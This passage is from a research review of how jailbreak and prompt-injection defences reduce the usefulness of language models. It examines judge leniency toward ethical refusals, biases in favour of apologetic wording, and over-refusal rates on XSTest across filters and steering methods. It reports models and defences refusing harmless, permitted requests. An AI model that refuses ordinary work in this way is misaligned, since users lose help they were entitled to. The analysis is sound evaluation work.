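"Win rate" here means the share of outright wins, so a tie does not count as a win. Among users, ordinary answers won 36% of the time. Pasch estimated the users' penalty for an ethical refusal at 37 points instead of 32 in an earlier paper on the same votes, *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (2025), so the estimate probably depends somewhat on the choice of controls.

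GPT-4o penalised technical refusals about as much as users did, and Llama 3 70B penalised them 29 points more, so the judges weren't lenient towards refusals in general. Users disliked ethical refusals more than technical ones, while both judges penalised technical refusals more. Pasch calls this pattern a moderation bias.

### What the leniency does to a measured loss

If a defence adds ethical refusals on 5% of prompts and changes nothing else, multiplying 5% by the penalties gives a fall in win rate of 1.6 points with users as judges, 1.2 with Llama 3 70B and 0.6 with GPT-4o. A paper that used GPT-4o as its judge would therefore report well under half of the loss measured with users.

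The smaller loss is also much harder to detect. On AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, with yes-or-no verdicts and a paired analysis, the 95% interval would be about one point either way for both users and GPT-4o. It would exclude zero for the users' 1.6-point loss but not for GPT-4o's 0.6-point loss. For an 80% chance of detecting the loss, a researcher would need roughly 630 instructions with users as judges and about 5,200 with GPT-4o.

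Applying these figures to AlpacaEval requires several assumptions, including one about ties, which AlpacaEval counts as half a win. By that rule, ethical refusals scored 28.5% with users, 40.5% with GPT-4o and 34.5% with Llama 3 70B. Ordinary answers score close to 51% with all three, because they make up 87% of all answers and the overall average has to be 50%. Without controls, the penalty for an ethical refusal is therefore about 23 points with users, 11 with GPT-4o and 17 with Llama 3 70B. Refusals on 5% of prompts would lower the win rate by about 1.2, 0.5 and 0.8 points respectively. Counting ties as half a win narrows the gap between users and the LLM judges, but users still penalise refusals more.

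Some refusals in the Arena data faced another refusal, whereas AlpacaEval's reference model usually answers. In Pasch's earlier paper, ethical refusals won only 4% of users' votes against ordinary answers. The penalty for refusing is therefore probably larger against AlpacaEval's reference than in the Arena data, for users and perhaps for judges too. Length control can then remove part of the judge's penalty, since refusals are short.

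The most important assumption is that judges score refusals of plainly harmless requests the same way they score the refusals in the Arena data. Utility by definition concerns harmless requests, but many of the Arena refusals were responses to requests that were at least a little sensitive.

### Harmless requests and sensitive ones

To see how sensitive the refused requests were, Pasch ran them through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content such as violence, hate and help with crime. It flagged only 30% of the prompts that had drawn an ethical refusal. The rest included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Users rarely preferred refusals in either group, with win rates of 11% on flagged prompts and 7% on the others. The rate was higher for requests involving illegal activity (15%) and hate (17%), though the hate category had only 41 cases.

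That split covers only users' votes. The closest evidence on judges comes from *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 45 requests that look harmless, such as one for classic jokes, and gave each a benign motive and a malicious one. The benign user is collecting jokes for a coffee-table book, while the malicious one wants jokes to turn against some group. Six automatic evaluators scored five kinds of reply, from a flat refusal to full compliance. One was GPT-4o acting as a judge, and the others were reward models, which developers train to score answers during preference training.

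When the same request came with a stated malicious motive, most of the evaluators switched from favouring compliance to favouring refusal. Their tolerance of refusals therefore depends on how harmful the request appears. For a harmless request like scaling a recipe, a judge may well penalise a refusal about as harshly as a user would, and the 0.6 points above would be too low.

Safety defences mostly refuse requests that resemble harmful ones, and seldom refuse plainly harmless ones, such as requests for recipes. An LLM judge might also see a reason to refuse the requests that resemble harmful ones, in which case it would be most lenient towards the mistakes that defences tend to make. None of these studies compared how users and judges score refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, so the extent of this leniency is unknown.

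The same experiment suggests a bias in the other direction for evasive answers. Zheng, Hu and colleagues also had 480 people rate the replies. Of the replies that withheld something, people most liked "partial compliance", which gives general information without usable detail or an explicit refusal. It lowered their ratings about half as much as a flat refusal did. The automatic evaluators often ranked it lowest. If a developer replaced flat refusals with partial compliance, people would probably be happier, but an LLM judge's scores might show a larger loss of utility.

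### Why judges might be lenient

The treatment of ties explains part of the gap. Users called 41% of the comparisons involving an ethical refusal ties, more than twice the rate of either judge. GPT-4o gave these refusals far more wins than users did but almost the same share of losses. Counting ties as half a win cuts the raw gap between users and GPT-4o from 23 points to 12, and the gap for Llama 3 70B from 19 points to 6. Ties probably don't explain the whole gap, because users also called 39% of the comparisons involving technical refusals ties. If the judges differed from users only in avoiding ties, they should have looked lenient on technical refusals too, and neither did.

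The judges probably favoured refusals even on some prompts that the moderation tool considered acceptable. By a rough calculation, if GPT-4o had given refusals on unflagged prompts the same 7% win rate that users did, refusals on flagged prompts would have had to win 87% of the time to produce the overall 31%. For Llama 3 70B, the figure is 74%. Rates that high are hard to believe, especially since the two models being compared probably both refused many of the flagged prompts. However, the moderation tool misses some problematic prompts, so some unflagged prompts may have deserved a refusal.

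Pasch leans towards safety training as the explanation for LLM judges' leniency towards ethical refusals. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may also reward refusals when it acts as a judge, which would explain why the leniency doesn't extend to technical refusals. This remains a hypothesis because the study examined the judges' verdicts but not their training. A direct test would have two copies of one model, one with safety training and one without, judge the same pairs of responses.

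A judge could also react to the wording of a refusal more than to the decision to refuse. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, added an apologetic refusal sentence to the start of an answer and asked eleven judges whether the original or the altered version was safer. The correct verdict was a tie, since the rest of the answer was unchanged. The table gives the share of verdicts for the apologetic version minus the share for the original. The last column comes from a more realistic test where the researchers added the apology to all of one model's answers and compared them with another model's.

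| Judge | Net preference for the apology | Change in a model's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 points | +15 points |
| GPT-4o | +83 points | +13 points |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 points | +6 points |
| Command R Plus | −2 points | +1 point |
| Command R | −49 points | −8 points |

This test used the same GPT-4 Turbo snapshot that AlpacaEval 2.0 used as its judge. Command R's opposite reaction suggests that the preference comes from how developers train particular models and isn't common to all LLM judges. But the judges here had to pick the safer answer, and an apology is a more natural cue for safety than for helpfulness. A judge asked to pick the better answer might respond to an apology much less.

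### Whether the user or the judge is right

LLM judges are usually measured against human preference, and by that standard GPT-4o is wrong about ethical refusals. Pasch declines to draw that conclusion and takes no side on how often models should refuse. A refusal can protect a child or meet a legal duty while annoying the person who typed the prompt, who on Chatbot Arena is also the voter. If someone asks for help with a crime and only one of the two models gives it, they will probably vote for that model, but a judge that prefers the refusal has arguably made the better choice.

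The ratings collected by Zheng, Hu and colleagues support the same conclusion. Participants preferred full compliance whether they were told to adopt a benign or a malicious motive, and the motive made almost no difference to what they thought the model should have done. They were playing a role and may not have taken it seriously. Still, ratings that barely change when the motive is malicious are weak evidence that a refusal was a mistake.

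Users can also undervalue refusals for reasons unrelated to harm. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with hallucinated ones (fluent answers that the model made up) and least satisfied with refusals. If a defence made a model admit ignorance instead of inventing an answer, a score based on satisfaction would count that as a loss of utility.

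Refusing a harmless request protects nobody, so if a utility test contains only harmless requests, the judge's leniency towards refusals is an error and the users' verdict is the better guide. If the test set also contains requests that a careful model should decline, some of the apparent loss of utility is the defence working as intended. Researchers should remove those requests before the comparison, because the win rate can't separate correct refusals from a real loss of utility.

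Leniency does more damage when developers use the judge's scores to tune a defence. A developer who tries many settings and keeps the safest one with an acceptable win rate will tend to choose settings that refuse too much, because the judge marks down refusals less than users do. Pasch describes a similar loop in training, where models learn from judges that reward refusals and may later become judges.

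### What users do after a refusal

A vote on Chatbot Arena may exaggerate how much a refusal matters, because the voter sees the refusal beside another model's answer. Most users see only one reply. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) uses public logs of conversations with 15 models to study what users do after that reply.

Refusals cluster on risky prompts, and people who write those prompts tend to leave sooner whether or not they are refused, so comparing all refused users with all answered users would be misleading. For Koala-13B, an early open chat model, refused users continue the conversation 21 points less often before adjustment for the prompt, but only about 3 points less often after it.

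Kireyev's solution relies on the randomness in how models choose words, because of which the same model may refuse a prompt once and answer it another time. In one matched pair from the logs, two users of Vicuna-13B sent an identical request for a speech by a gangster, "a little more violent" than usual. The model refused one user, who left, and answered the other, who wrote again. When prompts are nearly identical, who gets refused depends in large part on chance, almost as if users had been assigned at random in an experiment.

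Kireyev found such pairs by converting each opening prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then looking for prompts whose numbers and moderation scores were similar. The main estimates use a related method that keeps all the conversations. It predicts from the prompt how likely a refusal was and how likely the user was to continue, then uses both predictions to make the refused and answered groups comparable. The two methods usually gave similar results, with a median difference of 1.2 points.

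Four of the models appeared in two sets of conversations, making 19 cases, of which 13 had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of these 13, a refusal lowered the chance that the user sent another message by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop, 17.4 points, was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The drop was smaller for later versions, at 13.4 points for November 2023 and 9.8 for January 2024. GPT-4o's refusals lowered the chance by 7.6 points in general traffic but by only 2.9 in a set chosen for risky prompts, so the effect depends on the users as well as the model.

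One of the six unclear cases shows why a user who sends another message isn't necessarily satisfied. GPT-3.5 Turbo's users appeared to continue more often after a refusal, by 8.2 points, though the interval ran from −5.9 to 22.2. Of their follow-ups to refusals, 41% were empty messages, which made the model try again, and 78% of the rest repeated or escalated the refused request. Conversely, a user who leaves after a good answer may have got everything they needed.

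The method assumes that nothing outside the prompt's measured content affects both whether the model refuses and what the user does next. An unmeasured jailbreak phrase that influences the model's response would break this assumption. In six of the 13 cases, a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of refusal to overturn the result, but a weaker one could overturn the other seven. All the conversations began in English, on sites that attract enthusiasts and testers. The analysis also excludes prompts with almost no moderation signal, so it can't show how people react when a model refuses an ordinary request, such as one for a recipe.

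Points of continued conversation don't convert into points of win rate, so these results don't determine whether 32 or 12 is the better penalty. They do show that some refusals make users leave even when no better answer is on the screen, so the votes are harder to dismiss as an effect of the side-by-side display.

### Newer judges and explicit instructions

Pasch's two judges date from 2024, and none of the later studies described here repeats the comparison with a current model. One of them, Llama 3 70B, is close to the Llama 3.1 70B judge that Luo and Han use to evaluate their defences. If the newer version behaves the same way, their win rates would capture about 70% of the penalty that users give an ethical refusal. It is unknown whether judges such as GPT-5.5 are still lenient towards these refusals, or by how much.

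Refusals on ethical grounds are still common. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classifies the reasons models give for refusing across 3,200 pairs of requests and responses, and finds that most models cite ethical grounds. The wording of a refusal can also matter to users. In Pasch's earlier paper, ethical refusals won more votes when they were longer or closer to the topic of the prompt. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, adding an explanation to infrequent refusals raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, still below satisfaction with the other kinds of answer. Rewording a defence's refusals could therefore change the win rate even if the number of refusals stays the same.

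One remedy is to tell the judge how to score refusals. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), which trains AI agents to use tools safely, instructs its judge to penalise refusals of benign tasks and to favour helpful completion in borderline cases. The paper gives an example of such an instruction but doesn't show how well it works on chat answers. Judges don't reliably follow instructions to ignore a feature, as the experiments on language showed, and an instruction that is too strong could make the judge harsher on refusals than users are. A researcher could test the instruction by rerunning Pasch's comparison with and without it and checking which version comes closer to users' votes on harmless prompts.

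Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that panels of judges reduced the effect of the apology but did not remove it, even when they chose judges for their resistance to such cues.

A more dependable approach is to score refusals without the judge. GPT-5.5 agreed moderately to highly with human labels when it sorted refusals for *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, and Pasch's classifier is public. A researcher can use either to find the refusals, check them by hand, and count each refusal of a harmless request as a loss. If the answers they replaced would have scored 50%, refusals on 5% of prompts lower the win rate by 2.5 points. This is a larger drop than users' votes would produce, since users sometimes prefer a refusal or call a tie, so it works best as an upper limit reported beside the judge's own figure.

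## What win rates have shown about defences, and what they miss

Luo and Han made the widest comparison of defences by win rate, testing 15 that a developer can add to an existing model without retraining it. They used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to judge the answers and averaged the relative change in length-controlled win rate over three models. With no defence, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 73.3%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 79.7% and GPT-4o 80.2%, all against the same unnamed reference model.

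| Kind | Defence | Average change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Prompt Guard 2, a very small classifier | −0.8% |
| Input filter | GPT-OSS-safeguard, a 20-billion-parameter model | −6.7% |
| Input filter | Perplexity filter, which rejects improbable text | −8.9% |
| Input filter | WildGuard | −9.6% |
| Added text | In-context defence, ten sample refusals | −1.5% |
| Added text | Self-Reminder, safety instructions | −6.7% |
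| Added text | Defensive Prompt Patch, an optimised suffix | −7.1% |
| Added text | Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO), another optimised suffix | −16.3% |
| Output filter | Llama Guard 3 | −4.1% |
| Output filter | WildGuard | −6.8% |
| Output filter | YuFeng-XGuard | −7.4% |
| Output filter | GuardReasoner | −8.3% |
| Output filter | OpenAI's moderation service | −16.6% |

This table omits the worst results because, at each stage, Luo and Han carried forward only the four single defences that kept the most utility. They dropped SmoothLLM and Prompt Adversarial Tuning, which also alter the prompt, so these must have reduced utility at least as much as RPO did. They also dropped two more input filters, which must have reduced it at least as much as WildGuard did.

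The kind of defence predicts little about how much utility is lost, since each of the three kinds includes a defence with a small loss and one with a large loss. Utility loss doesn't track protection either. Prompt Guard cut attack success by 54% on average, while RPO cut it by 2%.

The averages also hide large differences between models. GuardReasoner lowered Llama's score by 1.8 points, but Gemini's by 9.0 and GPT-4o's by 8.8. A developer who tested it only on Llama, the small open model, would have expected about a fifth of the loss measured on the two commercial models.

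Combining defences added surprisingly little to the loss of utility. A pair of input filters reduced utility by 7.0% and a pair of output filters by 7.4%, yet all four together reduced it by 7.8%. Luo and Han conclude that well-chosen combinations give substantial safety with minimal loss of utility. Some overlap between the losses is expected, because developers train these filters to recognise the same harmful requests, and a request that one filter has blocked can't be lost again. But the overlap is so large that blocking may not have caused the losses at all.

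### Checking one loss against the number of blocked requests

Llama Guard on the output side took GPT-4o from 80.2% to 76.4%. A filter that only blocks leaves every other answer as it was, so its effect on the raw win rate is easy to write down:

fall in win rate = share blocked × (average score of the blocked answers − average score of the refusals that replace them)

The term in brackets can't exceed 1, so the win rate can't fall by more than the share of requests blocked. Llama Guard's fall of 3.8 points therefore means that it blocked at least 3.8% of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, or 31. If the blocked answers were typical ones that scored about 80%, and the refusals scored nothing, it blocked about 38. The minimum is 71 for GuardReasoner and 117 for OpenAI's moderation service.

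These would be high rates for ordinary requests, and Luo and Han don't report in their appendices how many AlpacaEval instructions any filter blocked. The nearest evidence is from XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts worded like dangerous ones. Prompt Guard and WildGuard, used together as input filters, rejected three of the 250, or 1.2%. Yet the pair lowered GPT-5.4-mini's win rate by 5.3 points and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's by 8.2.

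An input filter reads only the prompt, so the two filters should block the same instructions whichever model they protect. Blocking alone could explain Gemini's loss only if they blocked at least 66 of the 805 instructions. It would be strange for them to reject 8% of everyday requests but only 1% of requests that researchers wrote to trigger such filters.

The scores of combined output filters also suggest that blocking did not cause most of the losses. In a combination, any one filter can reject an answer. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, every combination scored exactly the same as its lowest-scoring member. GPT-4o's results follow the same pattern, except that adding another filter to XGuard sometimes raised the score slightly, from 71.7% to 71.9%. If blocking caused the losses, WildGuard would have to have blocked nearly all of the 31 or more answers that Llama Guard blocked, and so on up to GuardReasoner.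 Filters from different developers might easily agree on a handful of sensitive requests, but they are unlikely to agree that well over dozens of harmless ones.

Length control could turn a few refusals into a large drop in win rate when the model usually writes longer answers than the reference. In the earlier example, the correction instead hid the effect of refusals because the model's other answers were exactly as long as the reference answers.

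Suppose a model's answers are all about 500 characters longer than the reference answers and win 80% of the time. A filter then replaces 1% of them with refusals that are 500 characters shorter than the reference and win 1% of the time. The raw win rate falls only to 79.2%. But because the short answers lose badly, the regression attributes much of the model's success to length. With a negligible penalty on the length coefficient and no instruction term, the estimated win rate at equal length is about 17%, midway between the two groups in log-odds.

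The official penalty and the normal spread of answer lengths would make this effect far smaller. Still, the effect means that the blocking bound doesn't hold for a length-controlled score, which is what Luo and Han report. It could also explain how an extra filter can raise a score, because each new refusal changes the fit. The direction of the effect is plausible here, since the reference model was probably weak and its answers may well be shorter than GPT-4o's.

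Regenerated answers could also be the cause. If the researchers ran GPT-4o again for each defence instead of filtering one saved set of answers, the text could differ even at zero temperature. But random differences should raise the score about as often as they lower it, and all 16 output-filter configurations scored below undefended GPT-4o. A systematic difference between the runs, such as a changed setting, would better explain the lower scores.

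None of these explanations accounts for everything. GuardReasoner alone lowered GPT-4o's score by 8.8 points, but a pipeline of six defences that included it raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by 1.2 points. Researchers could find out why by rerunning the released code, counting the rejections and computing the raw win rate. Until someone does, the 3.8 points are weak evidence that Llama Guard blocks answers to one ordinary user in 25.

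### Defences that change how the model writes

Some defences alter the model's computation while it writes. They can change every answer, so a bound based on blocked requests doesn't apply to them. Dang and colleagues compared eight such defences, including TERM. Most of these steer the model, meaning they shift its internal activations along a direction associated with refusal or harm. Dang and colleagues name GPT-4o as the judge of refusals, but describe the AlpacaEval figures only as pairwise win rates. The table gives the results on Llama-3.1-8B, with over-refusal averaged over XSTest and OKTest, a similar set of 300 prompts.

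| Defence | Head-to-head win rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% by definition | 5.6% |
| TERM | 50.5% | 1.4% |
| AdaSteer | 50.0% | 2.1% |
| Surgical | 47.3% | 17.6% |
| InferAligner | 47.2% | 19.5% |
| Jailbreak Antidote | 45.9% | 8.6% |
| CAST | 37.8% | 5.0% |
| ROSE | 2.8% | 9.5% |
| Self-CD | 2.3% | 6.3% |

Win rates and refusal rates measure different problems. Surgical and InferAligner more than tripled over-refusal, but their win rates were within three points of parity. CAST refused slightly fewer harmless prompts than the undefended model, but its answers still clearly lost. In the most extreme case, ROSE reduced over-refusal on Qwen2.5-7B from 5.0% to 3.0%, while the judge preferred its answers only 1% of the time. Reporting refusals alone could have made ROSE look like an improvement.

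Scores of 1% to 3% are low enough to raise doubts about the set-up. ROSE and Self-CD contrast two sets of predictions, and too strong a contrast might garble or truncate the text. The original experiments with these methods may have used a weaker contrast, so the figures are better evidence about these runs than about the methods in general.

TERM's win rates near 50% come from three models on which it also reduced over-refusal. On Qwen3-14B, over-refusal rose from 2.9% to 7.4%, and Dang and colleagues report no win rate for that model. They do report changes on individual prompts, which few papers do. Of 550 harmless prompts, TERM made the model refuse 33 it had previously answered and answer nine it had previously refused. An average would show only the net increase of 24 refusals, but a developer whose customers send requests like those 33 would want to know about them.

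Win rates are least settled for defences that retrain the model, as the dispute over SecAlign showed. Safety training by the companies that build commercial models is even harder to assess. It may affect usefulness more than any added filter, but outside researchers rarely have a version of the same model without it for comparison. The published win rates therefore measure how much an extra defence reduces the usefulness of a model that has usually had safety training already.

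### Why over-refusal tests can contradict the win rate

XSTest's score is simply the share of its harmless but alarming-looking prompts that the system refuses. OR-Bench is another test of this kind. Such prompts are rare in AlpacaEval, so a defence can fail one test and pass the other. Luo and Han ran both on two newer models, with these results:

| Defences | GPT-5.4-mini: win rate | GPT-5.4-mini: XSTest rejections | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: win rate | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: XSTest rejections |
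|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 0% | 81.2% | 0% |
| Two input filters, Self-Reminder and three output filters | 85.4% | 7.6% | 80.8% | 8.0% |
| Two input filters and two output filters | 82.6% | 8.0% | 79.2% | 7.2% |
| Prompt Guard and WildGuard on the input | 78.9% | 1.2% | 73.0% | 1.2% |

On GPT-5.4-mini, the six-part pipeline raised the win rate by 1.4% in relative terms but rejected 19 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts. The two input filters rejected only three of those prompts but lowered the win rate by 6.3%, so win rate and XSTest rank the two defences in opposite order.

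Luo and Han looked at the pipeline's rejections and found extreme boundary cases, such as questions about a fictional character's credit card details. They take the high win rate as a sign that these rejections don't reduce perceived utility, but the AlpacaEval judge never saw those prompts, so the win rate doesn't support that conclusion. If one AlpacaEval instruction in 50 resembled an XSTest prompt and the pipeline rejected 7.6% of those, it would block about one instruction out of 805. That would barely change the win rate, but a user who often writes about crime or medicine would notice the rejections.

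They suggest that the score rose because Self-Reminder prompted clearer answers. That may be right for GPT-5.4-mini, but Self-Reminder alone lowered the scores of the three earlier models by 6.7% on average.

The zero in the first row may also be too low. Undefended Llama-3.1-8B refused 7.2% of XSTest's prompts in Dang and colleagues' test, where a judge decided whether the answer had any substance. If Luo and Han's "rejected queries" are only those the filters rejected, they would have missed any refusals that Self-Reminder caused the model itself to write.

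A refusal count also doesn't measure the quality of the remaining answers. The survey by Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both refusals and response quality on XSTest's harmless prompts. On Qwen3.5-4B, a defence called Intention Analysis raised refusals from 2.4% to 23.2%, while average response quality barely changed, from 67.3% to 66.8%. If refusals scored zero, the remaining answers must have averaged about 87%. In that case, the defence left nearly a quarter of the prompts unanswered but improved the answers to the rest, which neither the refusal rate nor the average quality shows alone.

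Four of the defences in the survey also appear in the table of win rate changes above, and both studies include Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Defence | Change in win rate, three models (Luo and Han) | XSTest refusals, Llama-3.1-8B (Mia and colleagues) | Response quality, Llama-3.1-8B (Mia and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8.0% | 67.9% |
| In-context defence | −1.5% | 7.2% | 68.8% |
| Self-Reminder | −6.7% | 22.0% | 69.1% |
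| RPO | −16.3% | 57.2% | 46.3% |
| Prompt Guard | −0.8% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

The win rate and the refusal rate rank the defences in the same order if Prompt Guard is excluded, since its total refusal probably reflects its settings. Across the studies, RPO lowers utility a lot and the in-context defence lowers it only a little. This is some evidence that win rates on ordinary requests are informative about borderline ones, though the comparison covers only three defences. Self-Reminder is again hard to interpret, because it nearly tripled refusals while average quality rose slightly.

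The loss of utility also depends heavily on the model. Erase-and-Check left refusals almost unchanged on Qwen3.5-4B, at 2.8%, but raised them from 8.0% to 46.8% on Llama-3.1-8B. With JBShield, the refusal rate was 39.6% on Qwen and 87.6% on Llama. No defence improved overall utility, which combines several graded qualities, on both models. Only Self-Reminder improved it on Qwen, and only the in-context defence and Self-Eval, which has the model itself check for harm, improved it on Llama.

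### What exam-style tests add

Exams can expose damage that a judge overlooks, as TERM's effect on Qwen's maths showed. The results for all three models are:

| Model | Head-to-head win rate | GSM8K (maths) | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.9% | 91.1% → 87.3% | 73.8% → 73.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% | 86.9% → 84.2% | 70.8% → 70.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.8% | 88.3% → 88.2% | 73.8% → 73.8% |

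TERM's win rate was highest on the model whose maths score fell most and lowest on the model whose maths score did not fall. Qwen solved 50 fewer of GSM8K's 1,319 problems, far more than sampling error would explain. Llama solved 36 fewer, which is borderline significant if the two runs are treated as independent. Dang and colleagues describe general capability as comparable, which is fair for MMLU but generous for Qwen's maths.

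The damage may not have shown up on MMLU because its questions can be answered with a single letter. TERM can intervene at every token, so a worked solution gives it many chances to disrupt a step, and one wrong step can make the final answer wrong. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it suggests using exams that require long answers to evaluate defences that act as the model writes.

Two exams can also give conflicting results for a retrained model. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) fine-tuned five reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The training teaches a model to respond to a prompt containing an attack as it would to the clean prompt. One method trains the model on the text it should write, much as StruQ does, and the other trains its internal activations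 to match those on the clean prompt.

Shah and colleagues measured the utility of the defences against prompt injection using MMLU and accuracy on clean items from five classification tasks in OpenPromptInjection. Both defences roughly preserved both scores on most models. The exception was Phi-4-reasoning, where training on text caused accuracy on the clean items to collapse. Its MMLU score did not collapse, so a paper that used MMLU alone would have reported little loss of utility. The researchers found settings that avoided the damage, but those settings weakened the defence against attackers who adapt to it.

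Mixing ordinary instructions into the training recovered lost utility, especially for the method that trains on text. How much utility such a defence loses therefore depends partly on training data unrelated to attacks. A head-to-head win rate would have shown whether that data changed the models' open-ended answers, which neither exam measures.

### Uses that none of these tests cover

Every utility test above grades the response to a single request, so none measures how a defence affects a long conversation, where errors can accumulate. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of turns and the errors are independent, about 18% of 20-turn conversations will contain at least one block. Real errors probably cluster because, for example, a user writing a crime novel keeps using the same words. Fewer conversations would then be affected, but some would become unusable. A 1% loss on AlpacaEval is compatible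 with either pattern.

Agents that use tools face a similar problem, since an agent may read dozens of documents before it finishes a task and one false alarm can stop it. The measured losses are larger than in most chat results. In the AgentDojo example described at the start, a detector's false alarms eliminated about two-fifths of GPT-4o's successes on tasks with no attack. Mia and colleagues ran their models inside an agent that could call tools, but their quality scores cover the final answers to XSTest prompts, which don't require a long chain of actions.

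AlpacaEval's judge has no answer key, so a fluent wrong answer can win. TERM's maths results show that this matters for defences, and maths errors are relatively easy to detect because anyone can check the result. A defence that made a model slightly worse at recalling drug doses or case law might leave both its win rate and its GSM8K score unchanged. MMLU includes professional subjects, but answering its multiple-choice questions is very different from writing a treatment plan.

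Specialists are also likely to trigger more false alarms than the average user, since pharmacists ask about lethal doses and security engineers ask how exploits work. None of the studies in this section measures utility on such work. The closest evidence is GPT-5.4's frequent refusal of legitimate requests that resembled fraud, described at the start. XSTest may give some indication of the problem, but its prompts are mostly short questions rather than professional tasks.

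Tasks that depend on exact text are another gap, especially for defences that rewrite the prompt. *AlcaTRAz* inserts punctuation marks at chosen points in every prompt to disrupt attacks. Gemma 3 12B graded the answers to short harmless questions from 0 to 10, and the defence lowered the average over 33 models only from 8.62 to 8.35. Direct grades like these are easier to interpret than a win rate because they don't depend on a reference model. But the top grade means only that the answer was complete and direct, so an answer can lose style or depth with little effect on its grade. Stray punctuation may also do more harm to a request to debug a line of code or proofread a sentence than to a question about travel, and a test on short questions doesn't measure that harm.

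Defences can also make users wait longer, which win rates don't measure. In Mia and colleagues' tests, SmoothLLM, which runs several altered copies of each prompt, raised the average response time on Qwen3.5-4B from 72 to 825 seconds. TERM kept 94% of the undefended model's writing speed. Luo and Han's six-part pipeline added about two seconds per answer on Llama-3.1-8B, and its filters needed 43 billion parameters in total, more than five times the size of the model they protected.

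The choice of models also limits the results. Luo and Han turned reasoning off in the models that support it, and the newest ones they tested are small. They acknowledge exploring the most capable models less, partly because attacks on those rarely succeeded and partly because of the expense. A filter's false alarms on incoming prompts should carry over to a stronger model, since its decisions don't depend on which model will answer. The effects of added instructions, steering and retraining may not carry over, and the differences between Qwen and Llama give little reason to assume they will.
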